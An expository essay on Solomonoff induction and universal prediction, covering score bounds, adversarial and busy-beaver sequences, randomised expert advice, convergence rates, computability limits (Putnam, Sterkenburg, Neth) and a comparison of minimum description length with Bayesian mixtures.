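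Now suppose every coin is head-biased and the player learns the bias after each answer. This simplifies Dai's set-up, in which the player never learns it. The fixed rule gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when the toss is heads and 0.1 when it is tails. Its expected score is 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = −0.469 bits per coin, while a player who knows the machine scores 0.

A Bayesian learner that gives "always head-biased" a prior weight of 1/1024 has an expected loss of at most 10 bits, however many coins are tossed. The fixed rule, by contrast, passes 10 bits after about 21 coins and has lost around 469 bits after a thousand.

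The limit holds in expectation here because the game scores only the answers about bias, while the learner also updates on the tosses. For instance, suppose the other 1023/1024 of the weight is on "always tail-biased". The learner loses 6.8 bits on the first coin if the first toss is heads and 13.2 bits if it is tails, for an expected loss of 7.5 bits. Finding out that the first coin is head-biased then rules out the rival hypothesis, so the learner loses nothing more.

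Dai also claimed a constant limit for the original set-up, but that claim is slightly too strong. Under one hypothesis, coin number t is tail-biased with probability 1/(t+1). If the player sees only tosses, this hypothesis differs so little from "always head-biased" that its weight never falls to zero. In round t the learner then loses an expected amount roughly proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. This sum grows only logarithmically, so the learner still ends up far ahead of the fixed rule.

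A commenter defended the fixed rule as a minimax strategy, which gives the best guaranteed result against a malicious machine. Another replied that a universal prior would lose only a constant amount of score even against such a machine. This is correct if the game also scores predictions of the tosses, because the fixed rule then corresponds to a hypothesis in the mixture.

### Three games

The guarantee depends heavily on the game's scoring rule. In each game below, the universal learner and a computable opponent face the same sequence of bits, which may be uncomputable.

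In the first game, both players state a probability for the next bit and receive the log score. The opponent's total score can exceed the learner's by at most a constant, as above.

In the second, they start with the same sum of money. In each round a player may bet any part of her money on 0 or 1 at even odds. A player who gives probability 0.9 to a 1 can stake 80% of her money on it, which multiplies her money by 1.8 if she is right and by 0.2 if she is wrong. In general, a player who bets this way and gives probability p to the actual bit multiplies her money by 2p. After n rounds her money has been multiplied by 2^n times the probability she gave to the whole string.

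Any way of betting corresponds to a way of stating probabilities, so this game is the first one without the logarithm. If the learner's score falls short of the opponent's by at most 10 bits, its fortune is at least 1/1024 of the opponent's. The learner could get the same result by dividing its money among all the hypotheses in proportion to their prior weights and betting each share according to that hypothesis's probabilities. The guarantee fails if the learner maximises its expected money, because it would then stake everything on the likelier bit in every round and go bankrupt at its first mistake.

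In the third game, each player must guess whether the next bit is 0 or 1. A correct guess wins a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and debts are allowed. The idea comes from Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, where a being with unlimited computing power works out the learner's next guess and makes the next bit the opposite, so the learner loses a dollar every round. The winnings of an opponent who always guesses 0 and another who always guesses 1 add up to zero, so after any number of rounds at least one of them isn't in debt. After a thousand rounds, the learner owes $1,000, and at least one of these two very simple opponents is at least $1,000 ahead of it.

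No computable sequence can do this. When the learner guesses wrong, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit of score. If a deterministic program with a weight of 1/1024 generates the data, the total loss is at most 10 bits, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes in total. Hutter also gives a bound for environments with real randomness. If an ideal predictor that knows the environment makes 10,000 mistakes on average, a learner that gives this environment a weight of 1/1024 makes at most about 540 more on average. These results don't apply to the sequence in the third game because computing it would require running the learner, which no program can do.

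The learner's probabilities nonetheless approach one half on this sequence. The learner always gives the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit in every round. The mixture includes a forecaster that always gives 50%, which loses exactly 1 bit in every round. By the score bound, the learner's losses beyond 1 bit a round have a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero. If this forecaster has a weight of 1/1024, that total is at most 10 bits. Each round in which the learner gives the actual bit a probability of 49% or less adds at least 0.0291 bits to the total, so there can be at most 343 such rounds.

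Ebtekar (2022) makes essentially the same argument in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, using programs that simply print the string. So in the first game, the learner does about as well as a fair-coin forecaster. In the third, it has to turn probabilities like 50.001% and 49.999% into a definite prediction, and on this sequence every prediction is wrong.

### Guessing at random

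The learner in the third game can protect itself by guessing at random. A person (or hypercomputer) who knows the learner's probabilities but has to choose each bit before the learner draws its guess can't make it wrong every time.

The theory for this is called prediction with expert advice. The learner receives predictions from a pool of experts, which can be people, programs or anything else that makes predictions, and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best expert. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes the standard method under log score as virtually identical to Bayes' rule, except that the experts need not follow any fixed strategy. The learner can average the experts' probabilities and needs no random numbers.

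Forced guesses are harder because the learner must choose 0 or 1 and can't average them. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the simplest approach, copying whichever expert has done best so far. This easily goes wrong with one expert that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, since the bits can keep putting one expert in the lead just before the other is right. Ebtekar hoped that the universal learner might avoid this problem because its pool also includes every computable pattern of switching. In the same thread, Tor Lattimore replied that no deterministic learner can avoid it. For any such learner, some sequence makes it wrong in all T rounds, while the better of the two constant experts makes at most T/2 mistakes.

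The randomised method reduces an expert's weight after each mistake, then uses the weights to choose the probability of guessing 1. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes a version that draws one of the experts at random. A bound that Hutter quotes from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues shows how much this helps. With N equally weighted experts, the best of whom makes L mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is at most

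L + 2.8 ln N + 4 √(L ln N)

For the two constant experts and 10,000 rounds, this comes to at most about 5,237 mistakes, compared with 10,000 for the learner that always picks the likelier bit. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) finds a similar factor of two, where an error rate of 25% with randomisation corresponds to 50% without it.

A learner that guesses in proportion to its own probabilities does worse than one that always backs the likeliest outcome, as in the play money bet on coloured lights. If each bit is a 1 with probability 60%, it is right 52% of the time instead of 60%. The number of extra mistakes grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the expert methods calculate their guessing probabilities differently.

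### Do such sequences matter?

Yudkowsky thought the third game proved little. In the 2009 discussion, he argued that a guarantee about beliefs should normally carry over to decisions unless the environment is "devilish". He thought that worrying about this exception meant assuming an opponent strictly smarter than oneself, which is the sort of assumption that leads people to randomise.

He is right about computable environments, as Hutter's bounds on mistakes prove. For uncomputable ones, his reply also depends on devilish sequences being rare. The universal prior can't be used to show that they are, because it includes no hypothesis that generates such a sequence. Showing it would require a wider prior that also covers uncomputable environments.

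Dai tried to find a case with no adversary, using the busy beaver function BB(n). This is roughly the largest number that any program of size n can print before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round the player bets on whether the next bit is 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays $1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100) dollars.

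The zeros soon become so rare that always betting on 1 is best. The universal learner keeps betting on 0 at rounds that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run, because it assigns a 0 there a probability above 2^(−100). The actual zeros come at rounds with no short description, where it bets on 1. So it repeatedly gives up 2^(−100) dollars for nothing, and its shortfall against always betting on 1 grows without limit.

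Dai's example shows that a universal learner can lose without an adversary, but it gives little reason to think that anyone will encounter such a sequence. The sequence is still uncomputable, and the stakes are so small that the loss takes an extremely long time to become noticeable. The human also starts with an advantage, because she knows what the sequence is, while the learner has to work from the bits alone.

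### Probabilities written as symbols

Dai also objected to the score bound itself. The proof requires the opponent's probabilities to come from a program, but a person can write down and reason with a probability she cannot calculate, such as 1/BB(100). If she believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101), she can see that the bet is worth taking without calculating either number. Dai concluded that such probabilities are real beliefs, and that a person who uses them might do better than the universal learner.

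Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see what decision problem this was supposed to win, since the mixture already contains every computable and consistent way of assigning probabilities. Abram Demski, another participant, suggested calling Dai's probabilities incompletely specified, because a reasoner can prove only some facts about them, and found it hard to see how they would lead to action. Dai answered that a person can sometimes prove that option A has a higher expected payoff than option B without being able to compute either payoff. He admitted that for other pairs of options the person could prove nothing, and that he had no theory of what to do then.

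BB(100) is a particular whole number, so some program prints it, and a program of modest length is enough. For BB(2^100), however, the shortest such program has something like 2^100 bits or more, even though the symbol takes only a few keystrokes to type. A forecaster who uses BB(2^100) may therefore outscore the universal learner by a constant that is finite but hopelessly large.

With an infinite sequence, even that limit disappears. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program consists of coin flips, and its binary digits pass every computable test of randomness. Let the sequence be the digits of Ω. A person who writes "the next bit is the next digit of Ω" in every round gives each actual bit probability 1, so her score is 0. Up to a constant, the universal learner does no better than a forecaster who gives each bit probability 1/2, so it loses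 about 1 bit per round. Dai is right that the bound fails if the rules allow symbolic answers.

But she doesn't know what the next bit is. If someone asks her to call out 0 or 1, she can only guess. She can use the notation to win a game, but no computer could work out her score, so the game would need an uncomputable referee. If she had a physical device that solved the halting problem, a possibility Dai also raised, she could compute the digits and win all three games, since she would no longer be a computable opponent.

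Dai argues that no prior can include everything that a person can define in symbols. A larger pool brings in new opponents but always leaves others out. In a simplified version of his construction, we start with any prior P over strings. For each n, we find the first string to which P gives a probability below 4^(−n), and we let a new prior P′ give that string at least 2^(−n). P′ has a short definition in terms of P, yet it exceeds P by a factor of more than 2^n on the nth string. No constant bounds all these factors, so P doesn't dominate P′.

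### Large constants

A commenter on *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* objected that the constants "could be terrible". A guarantee about the long run is no use, he said, if the first Graham's number of guesses are bad. (Graham's number is a famous integer far too large to write out in digits.)

Part of the answer is that the constant is a program length. In a deterministic environment, the learner loses at least 1 bit with every wrong guess, so it could make a Graham's number of mistakes only if the shortest program for the law of nature had at least that many bits. If the law fits into a megabyte on the machine that defines the prior, the learner makes at most about eight million mistakes. That may still be too many for some purposes, and a different choice of machine can raise the limit. No program computes K, so nobody can tell in general how large the limit is or how much of the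 loss is still to come.

The bound holds against every hypothesis, so the learner's score has to stay close to those of the simple hypotheses as well as the true one. Suppose the true law takes eight million bits to describe, and a rough approximation takes 1,000 bits but loses 0.01 bits a round to the truth. After n rounds, the learner's shortfall against the truth is at most 1,000 + 0.01n bits, and also at most eight million. The first limit is lower for about 800 million rounds. At a million rounds it is 11,000 bits, so the learner is doing nearly as well as the rough approximation long before it could have learned the whole law.

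Hutter argues that no other choice of weights would do much better. Any computable weighting scheme can serve as a code in which a hypothesis with weight v takes about log₂(1/v) bits to describe. The hypothesis's K is then at most that number plus the length of the scheme's description. So another scheme can improve the bound for any hypothesis by at most a constant, which may be large if the scheme is complicated.

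### A learner that nobody can run

Other commenters objected that the universal learner has an unfair advantage, because it can do calculations that its opponents can't. One wanted to classify it as science fiction. Another said that the optimality results no longer hold if a practical compression program replaces the universal learner, although a good compressor would still usually beat the fixed 90% rule.

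Dai replied that uncomputability shouldn't count against the universal prior. He suspected that people's actual priors are uncomputable too, and that we rely on proofs and heuristics to judge which option is best. His argument supports the universal prior as a standard to reason about, but it doesn't provide a program that anyone could run.

The two-line proof works for any mixture, including one that a computer can calculate, so the claim that the optimality results disappear is too strong. A computable mixture is just guaranteed to compete with fewer forecasters. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives the example of someone who bets on horse races after seeing everybody else's bets, and who soon does almost as well as the best of a billion other people. Under log score, a learner that gives a billion forecasters equal weight loses at most 30 bits relative to the best of them,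 and it only has to keep a running total for each one. Hutter mentions pools of finite-state machines, which are simple enough to compute quickly and are related to Lempel–Ziv data compression.

What a computable learner can't have is a guarantee against all computable opponents, because Putnam's argument rules that out.

Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, ask which pools of functions a computable learner can handle when it has to guess. In their game, an adversary presents a number, the learner guesses its label (0 or 1), and the adversary then reveals the label. After each round, they compare the learner with whichever function in the pool has made the fewest mistakes so far, which is a harder test than competing with one function chosen in advance. For example, if the pool contains every function that labels only finitely many numbers 1, then every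 finite list of consistent labels matches some function in the pool, so even an uncomputable learner can't keep up.

A computable learner with access to random bits can keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds exactly when some program can list a larger pool of computable functions that includes every function in the original pool and every function the adversary could imitate forever without contradicting the original pool at any finite stage. For some pools, a computable learner makes only finitely many mistakes as long as the labels fit the pool, but no computable learner can keep its regret low on arbitrary labels. If learners don't have to be computable, every pool that can be learned with finitely many mistakes can also be learned with low regret on arbitrary labels.

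## What a bounded loss of score says about convergence

If the true environment μ is among the learner's hypotheses, the learner's expected total shortfall against μ never exceeds log₂ (1/w(μ)) bits. The learner's predictions therefore converge to the true ones. The bound doesn't determine when this happens, and it doesn't imply that the learner ever finds out which hypothesis is true.

### From a finite total to small errors

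Let d_t be the learner's expected shortfall in round t, which is the relative entropy between μ's and ξ's probabilities for the next bit. Since scores add up over rounds, averaging the total shortfall over the strings x of n bits that μ generates (written E) gives

E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] = E[log₂ (μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ log₂ (1/w(μ))

None of the terms on the left is negative, and their sum stays below the same limit for every n. Only finitely many of them can exceed any given positive size, so they tend to zero. The sum of the d_t themselves has a finite expected value, so it is finite with probability 1, and d_t tends to zero on almost every sequence that μ generates. This is a stronger result than the average shortfall per round tending to zero. A learner that lost one bit in each of rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have an average shortfall tending to zero, but it would never stop making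 large errors.

The next step turns relative entropy into an error in probability. If the true probability of a 1 is q and the learner reports p, Pinsker's inequality states that the relative entropy is at least 2(p − q)², measured in natural logarithms. For q = 60% and p = 50%, this gives at least 0.02, or 0.0289 bits, and the actual figure is 0.0290. Adding up the rounds, as Hutter does, gives

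E[sum of squared errors] ≤ ½ ln (1/w(μ))

With the universal prior, the right-hand side is K(μ) · (ln 2)/2. Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978, up to an additive constant that depends on the machine.

If the shortest description of μ is 100 bits long, the expected sum of squared errors over an unlimited number of rounds is at most 34.7. Each round with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 3,470.

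An unlucky learner could make more large errors than that. An average of 3,470 only guarantees that the chance of 347,000 or more is at most 1%. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove a much better limit. They measure the error in a round by the Hellinger distance, which adds up (√ξ − √μ)² over the possible next symbols and is never smaller than the squared error. The probability that the sum of these distances exceeds ln (1/w(μ)) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For a 100-bit environment, ln (1/w(μ)) is 69.3. Errors above 0.1 in 8,000 rounds would push the sum to at least 80, so the chance of that many is below 0.5%.

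If the environment is deterministic, the argument is simpler and doesn't need averages. The learner's shortfall then equals its total loss. This loss can only rise and can't exceed log₂ (1/w(μ)), so it approaches a limit, and the amount still to be lost shrinks to zero. Hutter points out that the learner therefore becomes nearly certain of long stretches of the future as well as of the next bit.

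A learner can converge even if its shortfall has no fixed limit. One example is the learner that spreads its prior evenly over every bias of a coin. Its expected shortfall over a million fair flips is 8.9 bits, so on average at most about 310 of its predictions are off by more than 0.1. For a family of hypotheses with d adjustable parameters, Hutter gives a shortfall that grows like (d/2) ln n over n observations, so large errors still become very rare.

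### Convergence without a date

The 3,470 bad rounds could be the first 3,470 or could be scattered over the first trillion. Hutter (2005) writes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that "nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur."

He also corrects a textbook claim that the expected squared error must shrink faster than 1/t. Suppose the expected squared error is 1/√t when t is a cube (1, 8, 27 and so on) and zero otherwise. These errors add up to about 2.6, so they are consistent with a finite bound on the total. But at round one million (100 cubed), the expected squared error is 1/1,000, which is a thousand times larger than 1/t.

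A starker case is a learner with only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "1 for a million rounds, then 0". The prior odds are 2^20 to 1 in favour of the first, which is reasonable because writing down an arbitrary number around a million takes about 20 bits.

For a million rounds, both hypotheses predict a 1 with certainty, so the learner does too and loses no score. Its weights don't change, because the hypotheses make identical predictions. An observer would conclude that it had settled on "always 1". If the second hypothesis is true, the next bit is a 0, to which the learner gave a probability of about one in a million. It loses about 20 bits in that round, becomes certain of the second hypothesis, and loses nothing after that.

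The 20-bit loss is exactly what the score bound allows for a hypothesis with this prior weight, so the theorem and convergence both hold. The million perfect predictions gave no evidence about which of these two hypotheses was right about round 1,000,001.

The bound also applies from any later round onward, with the posterior weight in place of the prior weight, so the learner can lose at most log₂ (1/posterior weight of μ) further bits to μ. Throughout the first million rounds, this limit is about a millionth of a bit if "always 1" is true and 20 bits if the other hypothesis is true. The learner can calculate both limits but can't tell which one applies.

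Delaying the surprise adds little to the description. A switch after a billion rounds takes about 30 bits to specify, and a switch after 10^100 rounds may take fewer bits than one after some irregular number near a billion. A program of modest length can delay the switch by any number of rounds that a program of similar length can print. The largest such number grows with program length like the busy beaver function, so no computable function of the environment's complexity gives a round by which the learner's large errors will be over.

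The prior odds in this example also depend on the universal machine. On a machine that made the million-round program 20 bits shorter than "always 1", the odds would be reversed. The learner would be almost sure of a 0 after the same million 1s, and it would lose 20 bits if the 1s continued. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a shorter version, with all zeros against ten zeros followed by ones. Neth connects it with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A preference for simplicity favours green only if the language makes green simpler. Neth observes that long-run results don't help with this problem, because they don't constrain the prediction after any particular finite amount of data.

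### Predicting well without identifying the true hypothesis

The proof that the learner's predictions converge requires only the prior weight of μ and the dominance inequality. Hutter also describes an argument that the proof doesn't use, which he calls intuitive but non-rigorous. Hypotheses that differ significantly from μ should lose their posterior weight, and those that agree with μ should end up with all of it, so the predictions should converge.

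The posterior weight of μ is w(μ) divided by the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x). When μ generates the data, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who makes fair bets. Suppose μ is a fair coin and the learner gives the next bit an 80% chance of being a 1. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.6 if the bit is a 1 and by 0.4 if it is a 0. The two factors are equally likely and average to 1, so the expected ratio stays the same.

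Joseph Doob proved that if a player's fortune in a fair game can't fall below zero, it approaches a finite limit with probability 1. The chance that it ever reaches a hundred times its starting value is at most 1%. Applied to the ratio, these results mean that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis μ tends to a limit above zero with probability 1, and that the chance of this weight ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%.

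But its weight needn't approach 1. The universal prior includes many programs that make the same predictions in different ways. One program might print 1s forever, and another might do the same while calculating the digits of π and discarding them. Their scores are equal after every round, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If we read hypotheses as candidate worlds, these two may be different worlds, but we couldn't distinguish them by observation.

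Even hypotheses that disagree in every round after the first can stay in contention. An example in Hutter's 2005 paper shows this, although he uses it to make a different point. Under hypothesis A, the bit in round t is a 1 with probability 1/(2t³). Under hypothesis B, the probability is 1/(2t²). Both probabilities shrink so fast that a 1 may never appear. The probability that every bit is 0 is about 45% under A and 36% under B.

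Suppose A is true, the two hypotheses start with equal weights, and only zeros appear. The posterior weight of A then approaches 0.450/(0.450 + 0.358), or about 56%, and the weight of B approaches 44% rather than zero. The learner still predicts almost perfectly, because both hypotheses give the next 0 a probability close to 1.

Hutter's own point is that the ratio of the learner's probability to the true one tends to 1 with probability 1 for the bits that actually occur, but can grow without limit for bits that don't. At round one million in this example, the true probability of a 1 is 5 × 10^(−19), and the learner's probability is about 443,000 times too high. The absolute error is only about 2 × 10^(−13), so it has almost no effect on the score, though it could matter to someone who has staked an enormous sum on a 1.

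A learner does identify the true hypothesis when its rivals' predictions keep differing from the truth by a fixed amount. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a learner considers only the biases 50% and 60%. The true hypothesis gains an average of 0.029 bits a round on its rival. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the true hypothesis, the two have equal weight after about 340 rounds, and the rival's weight then shrinks exponentially.

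### When the data are not a typical sample from μ

The score bound holds on every sequence, but the convergence theorem assumes that μ generates the data. A small example from Hutter shows the difference. A learner gives equal weight to two coins, one that lands 1 a quarter of the time and one that lands 1 three quarters of the time. The data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever.

In the first round, the learner assigns probability 1/2 to a 1. The 0 then shifts the weights on the two hypotheses to 3/4 and 1/4, so the learner assigns probability 3/8 to the next 1. That 1 makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. The learner's predictions alternate between 1/2 and 3/8, so they never converge to either hypothesis's probability of 1/4 or 3/4, even though the learner and both hypotheses have exactly the same score after every even number of rounds.

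Each coin has probability zero of producing this sequence. A universal learner would also do much better on the sequence, because it has a hypothesis for the pattern. One might therefore hope that the universal learner converges to μ on every sequence that really looks like a sample from μ.

Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "looks like a sample" precise. In Leonid Levin's version, translated into scores, a sequence is random for μ if the universal learner's total score never exceeds μ's by more than some fixed number of bits. A long run of 1s doesn't count as random for a fair coin, because the learner outscores the coin by nearly one bit a round. The random sequences pass every computable test for patterns, and together they have probability 1 under μ.

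On a random sequence, the scores of the universal learner and μ stay within a constant of each other. Researchers published several supposed proofs that the learner's predictions must therefore converge to μ's. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that the argument had a gap, and that a counterexample later showed that the gap could not be fixed.

Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample consists of a sequence that is random for a fair coin and a universal learner whose predictions on it don't converge to 50%. Milovanov (2020) outlines how this can happen in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence*. A program can approach the sequence from below, making successive guesses that only increase when read as binary fractions. This lets us define a semimeasure Q that gives every 0 in the sequence a probability of 1. The true probability is 1/2, so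 half of Q's predictions are badly wrong. A universal mixture that gives Q a weight close to 1 makes bad predictions too.

Q scores one bit more than the fair coin at every 0. Because the sequence is random, Q's total score can exceed the fair coin's by at most a constant. Its losses at the 1s must therefore offset its gains at the 0s, so the total score doesn't reveal its errors.

Milovanov reports that Hutter and Tor Lattimore later extended the result to a wide class of other universal learners. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise reports that convergence on every random sequence fails in general. A learner can achieve this convergence by giving up something else. Hutter and Muchnik build a mixture that converges on all random sequences but doesn't dominate every hypothesis in Levin's class. Milovanov gets the same guarantee by predicting with the single computable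 measure that best explains the data.

These failures have little practical importance, since the exceptional sequences have probability zero under μ. But they show that two predictors' scores can stay close forever without their predictions converging.

### Patterns in part of the data

A different problem arises when only some bits follow a rule. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They say any child would learn to predict the even bits, but the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply if no computable process generates the odd bits.

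The motivation is classification. A program that learns to read handwriting receives an image, then its label, then another image, and so on. A simple rule may give the label for each image, but it is much less clear that any computable process generates the images.

The bound on the universal learner's total loss doesn't settle whether its predictions converge, because the total doesn't show where the losses occur. If each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, a forecaster that says 50% for each odd bit and copies it to predict the even one loses one bit of score every two rounds. The learner's total loss can exceed this by at most a constant, but the learner might stay within that bound by doing better than 50% on some of the odd bits and losing those gains on the even ones.

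Lattimore and colleagues prove that the learner learns the pattern if it rescales its two next-bit probabilities to sum to 1. More generally, suppose a program always finishes its calculation, either predicts the next bit or abstains, and never predicts wrongly on the sequence. If it makes infinitely many predictions, the probabilities that the rescaled learner gives to those bits tend to 1.

The proof starts from the programs that would print a wrong copy next. Cutting each one off at its first wrong copy turns it into a complete description of a finite string. All such descriptions of a string together have a weight of about 2^(−K) for that string. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved that, along any infinite sequence, this weight becomes negligible compared with M, the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string. The wrong copy's share of the probability therefore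 goes to zero. This proof doesn't use the score bound, and its guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's because it doesn't bound the total error along the way.

The result fails without rescaling, because on some sequences with this pattern M's probability for the correct even bit doesn't approach 1. The rescaled version succeeds on the same sequences, so the missing probability must belong to programs that never print another bit, rather than to the wrong bit. In effect, M learns what the next bit will be if there is one, but it keeps assigning some probability to the sequence stopping.

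### What computable learners lose

Putnam showed that no computable learner converges on every computable sequence. For any computable learner, he constructed a computable sequence on which it loses at least one bit of score in every round. The program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the learner's total loss relative to that program grows without limit.

Sterkenburg also considers a weaker requirement than computability, which is that a program can approximate the universal learner's next-bit probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise. He builds another sequence to show that this is impossible too.

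The program starts by writing 1s. "Always 1" is computable, so a universal learner must eventually give another 1 a probability above 1/2. The program can detect this from the rising estimates, because once an estimate passes 1/2, the true value has passed it too. The program then writes a 0, goes back to writing 1s until the learner again gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, writes another 0, and continues in this way forever. The sequence is computable, and it contains infinitely many 0s where the learner gave a 1 a probability above 1/2. The learner therefore fails to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts its being universal.

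A program can approximate M(x) from below, but it can't approximate the learner's predictions that way. The predictions are only limit computable, meaning that a program's estimates converge to them but need not improve steadily. Putnam's original argument still applies if we accept all limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for an optimal one among them. The argument is then about machines that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg notes that it also applies at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

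Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that we can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster has to stop approximating at some point and announce a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which isn't universal. He adds that the advice to approximate is nearly empty, since we can make any computable method count as an approximation by choosing a suitable universal machine and time limit.

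Neth turns this into a dilemma. When critics say that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that universal priors based on different machines converge. They rely on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, each assigns probability one to their merging as both are updated on the same data. Merging means that the largest difference between their updated probabilities, across all events including those about the infinite future, tends to zero. Any two universal priors satisfy the condition, because each dominates the other.

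When critics say that nobody can compute a universal prior, defenders appeal to approximations. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which can be constructed by Putnam's argument. Two different approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. So Neth concludes that defenders can't appeal to both convergence and approximation, because the universal priors converge but computable approximations to them may never agree.

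The disagreement can be extreme. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two becoming polarised, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event tends to 1.

Two learners with simple priors can polarise on the same data. Both put half their weight on a fair coin, but the first puts the other half on "always 1" and the second puts it on "always 0". Both then see nothing but 1s. After ten rounds, the first gives "always 1" a probability of 1024/1025. The second ruled out "always 0" at the first bit and has given each next bit a 50% chance of being 1 ever since, so it still gives an endless run of 1s a probability of zero. Their predictions will not converge, however many more 1s they see. Nobody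 would choose such crude priors as approximations to Solomonoff induction, but every computable prior has gaps of this kind somewhere.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to exclude the same events would make them converge. But Neth points out that they would all exclude some computable sequence in advance. That is a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

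Neth also considers a defender who says that the universal prior is what she really believes, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. He concedes that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior. He doubts that a physical agent can, but admits that the answer depends on what it takes for an agent to have one prior rather than another.

His argument is convincing against the claim that Solomonoff induction gives working scientists an objective prior. It matters less to someone who only wants a good score, because they can average two computable learners that disagree forever, giving each equal weight. By the score bound, the average never falls more than one bit behind the better of the two. In the example with the endless 1s, the average soon becomes nearly certain of the next 1, but it will fail on some other sequence because it is computable.

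## Settling on one good-enough model or averaging over many

The mixture averages the predictions of every hypothesis that still fits the data. The minimum description length (MDL) method predicts with only the best hypothesis so far. Like the mixture, MDL favours simple hypotheses, but it is much closer to a learner that looks for a good-enough model.

### Keeping one hypothesis

MDL treats learning as data compression. To send someone a string x, you can first describe a hypothesis ν and then use ν to encode x. The description takes log₂ (1/w(ν)) bits, which is K(ν) under the universal prior. The encoding takes about log₂ (1/ν(x)) bits, because an efficient code gives short codewords to the strings that ν makes probable. MDL chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total:

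log₂ (1/w(ν)) + log₂ (1/ν(x))

The second term is the Bayes score of ν with its sign reversed, so this is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight.

Suppose a fair-coin model takes 5 bits to describe, a model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time takes 15 bits, and 60% of the observed flips are heads. Encoding the flips takes 1 bit each under the fair-coin model and an average of 0.971 bits each under the 60% model. After 100 flips, the model and data together take 105 bits with the fair coin and about 112 with the 60% coin, so MDL chooses the fair coin. After 1,000 flips, the totals are 1,005 and 986 bits, so MDL chooses the 60% coin.

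Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study two ways of predicting with MDL. Static MDL picks the best hypothesis after each observation and uses that hypothesis's probability for the next bit. They point out that much of machine learning works roughly this way, since people often train a neural network with a penalty against overfitting and then predict with the trained network alone. Dynamic MDL finds the best total for x followed by a 0 and the best total for x followed by a 1, possibly from different hypotheses, and turns the two totals into probabilities. Fewer people use dynamic MDL because it takes more computation.

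### What settling costs

If the true environment μ is in the pool, the predictions of both kinds of MDL converge to the true ones with probability 1, as the mixture's do. The methods differ in how much error they can make along the way. The mixture's expected total squared error is at most ½ ln(1/w(μ)), which grows in proportion to K(μ). Poland and Hutter prove bounds for MDL that grow in proportion to 1/w(μ), which is 2^K(μ). For an environment with a 20-bit description, the bound is 6.9 for the mixture and about 11 million for static MDL.

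One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows where the exponential comes from. It has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. The true one predicts 1s forever. The other 1,023 each switch from predicting 1s to predicting 0s for good, each starting in a different round from 1 to 1,023.

The data are all 1s, so in each round the hypotheses that haven't yet failed are tied. Suppose static MDL breaks ties in favour of the one that switches soonest. It predicts a 0 with certainty, and when a 1 appears it moves to the next hypothesis, which makes the same mistake one round later. It is wrong 1,023 times in a row. Dynamic MDL has an equally good hypothesis for either continuation, so it gives each a probability of 50% in each of those rounds, for a total loss of 1,023 bits. The mixture gives a 0 a probability of 1/1024 in the first round, 1/1023 in the second, and so on, for a total loss of 10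 bits.

The reason is clear when every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Each mistake by static MDL rules out the hypothesis it was using, but perhaps no others. That hypothesis had at least as much weight as μ, so there can be fewer than 1/w(μ) such mistakes. When the mixture guesses the likelier bit, each mistake rules out at least half the remaining weight, so it makes at most log₂ (1/w(μ)) mistakes.

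This example depends heavily on the equal weights. Under the universal prior, "always 1" would start with more weight than nearly all of these rivals, and MDL would choose it almost at once. The exponential bound is a concern only when the truth is complicated and many simpler rivals fail one at a time.

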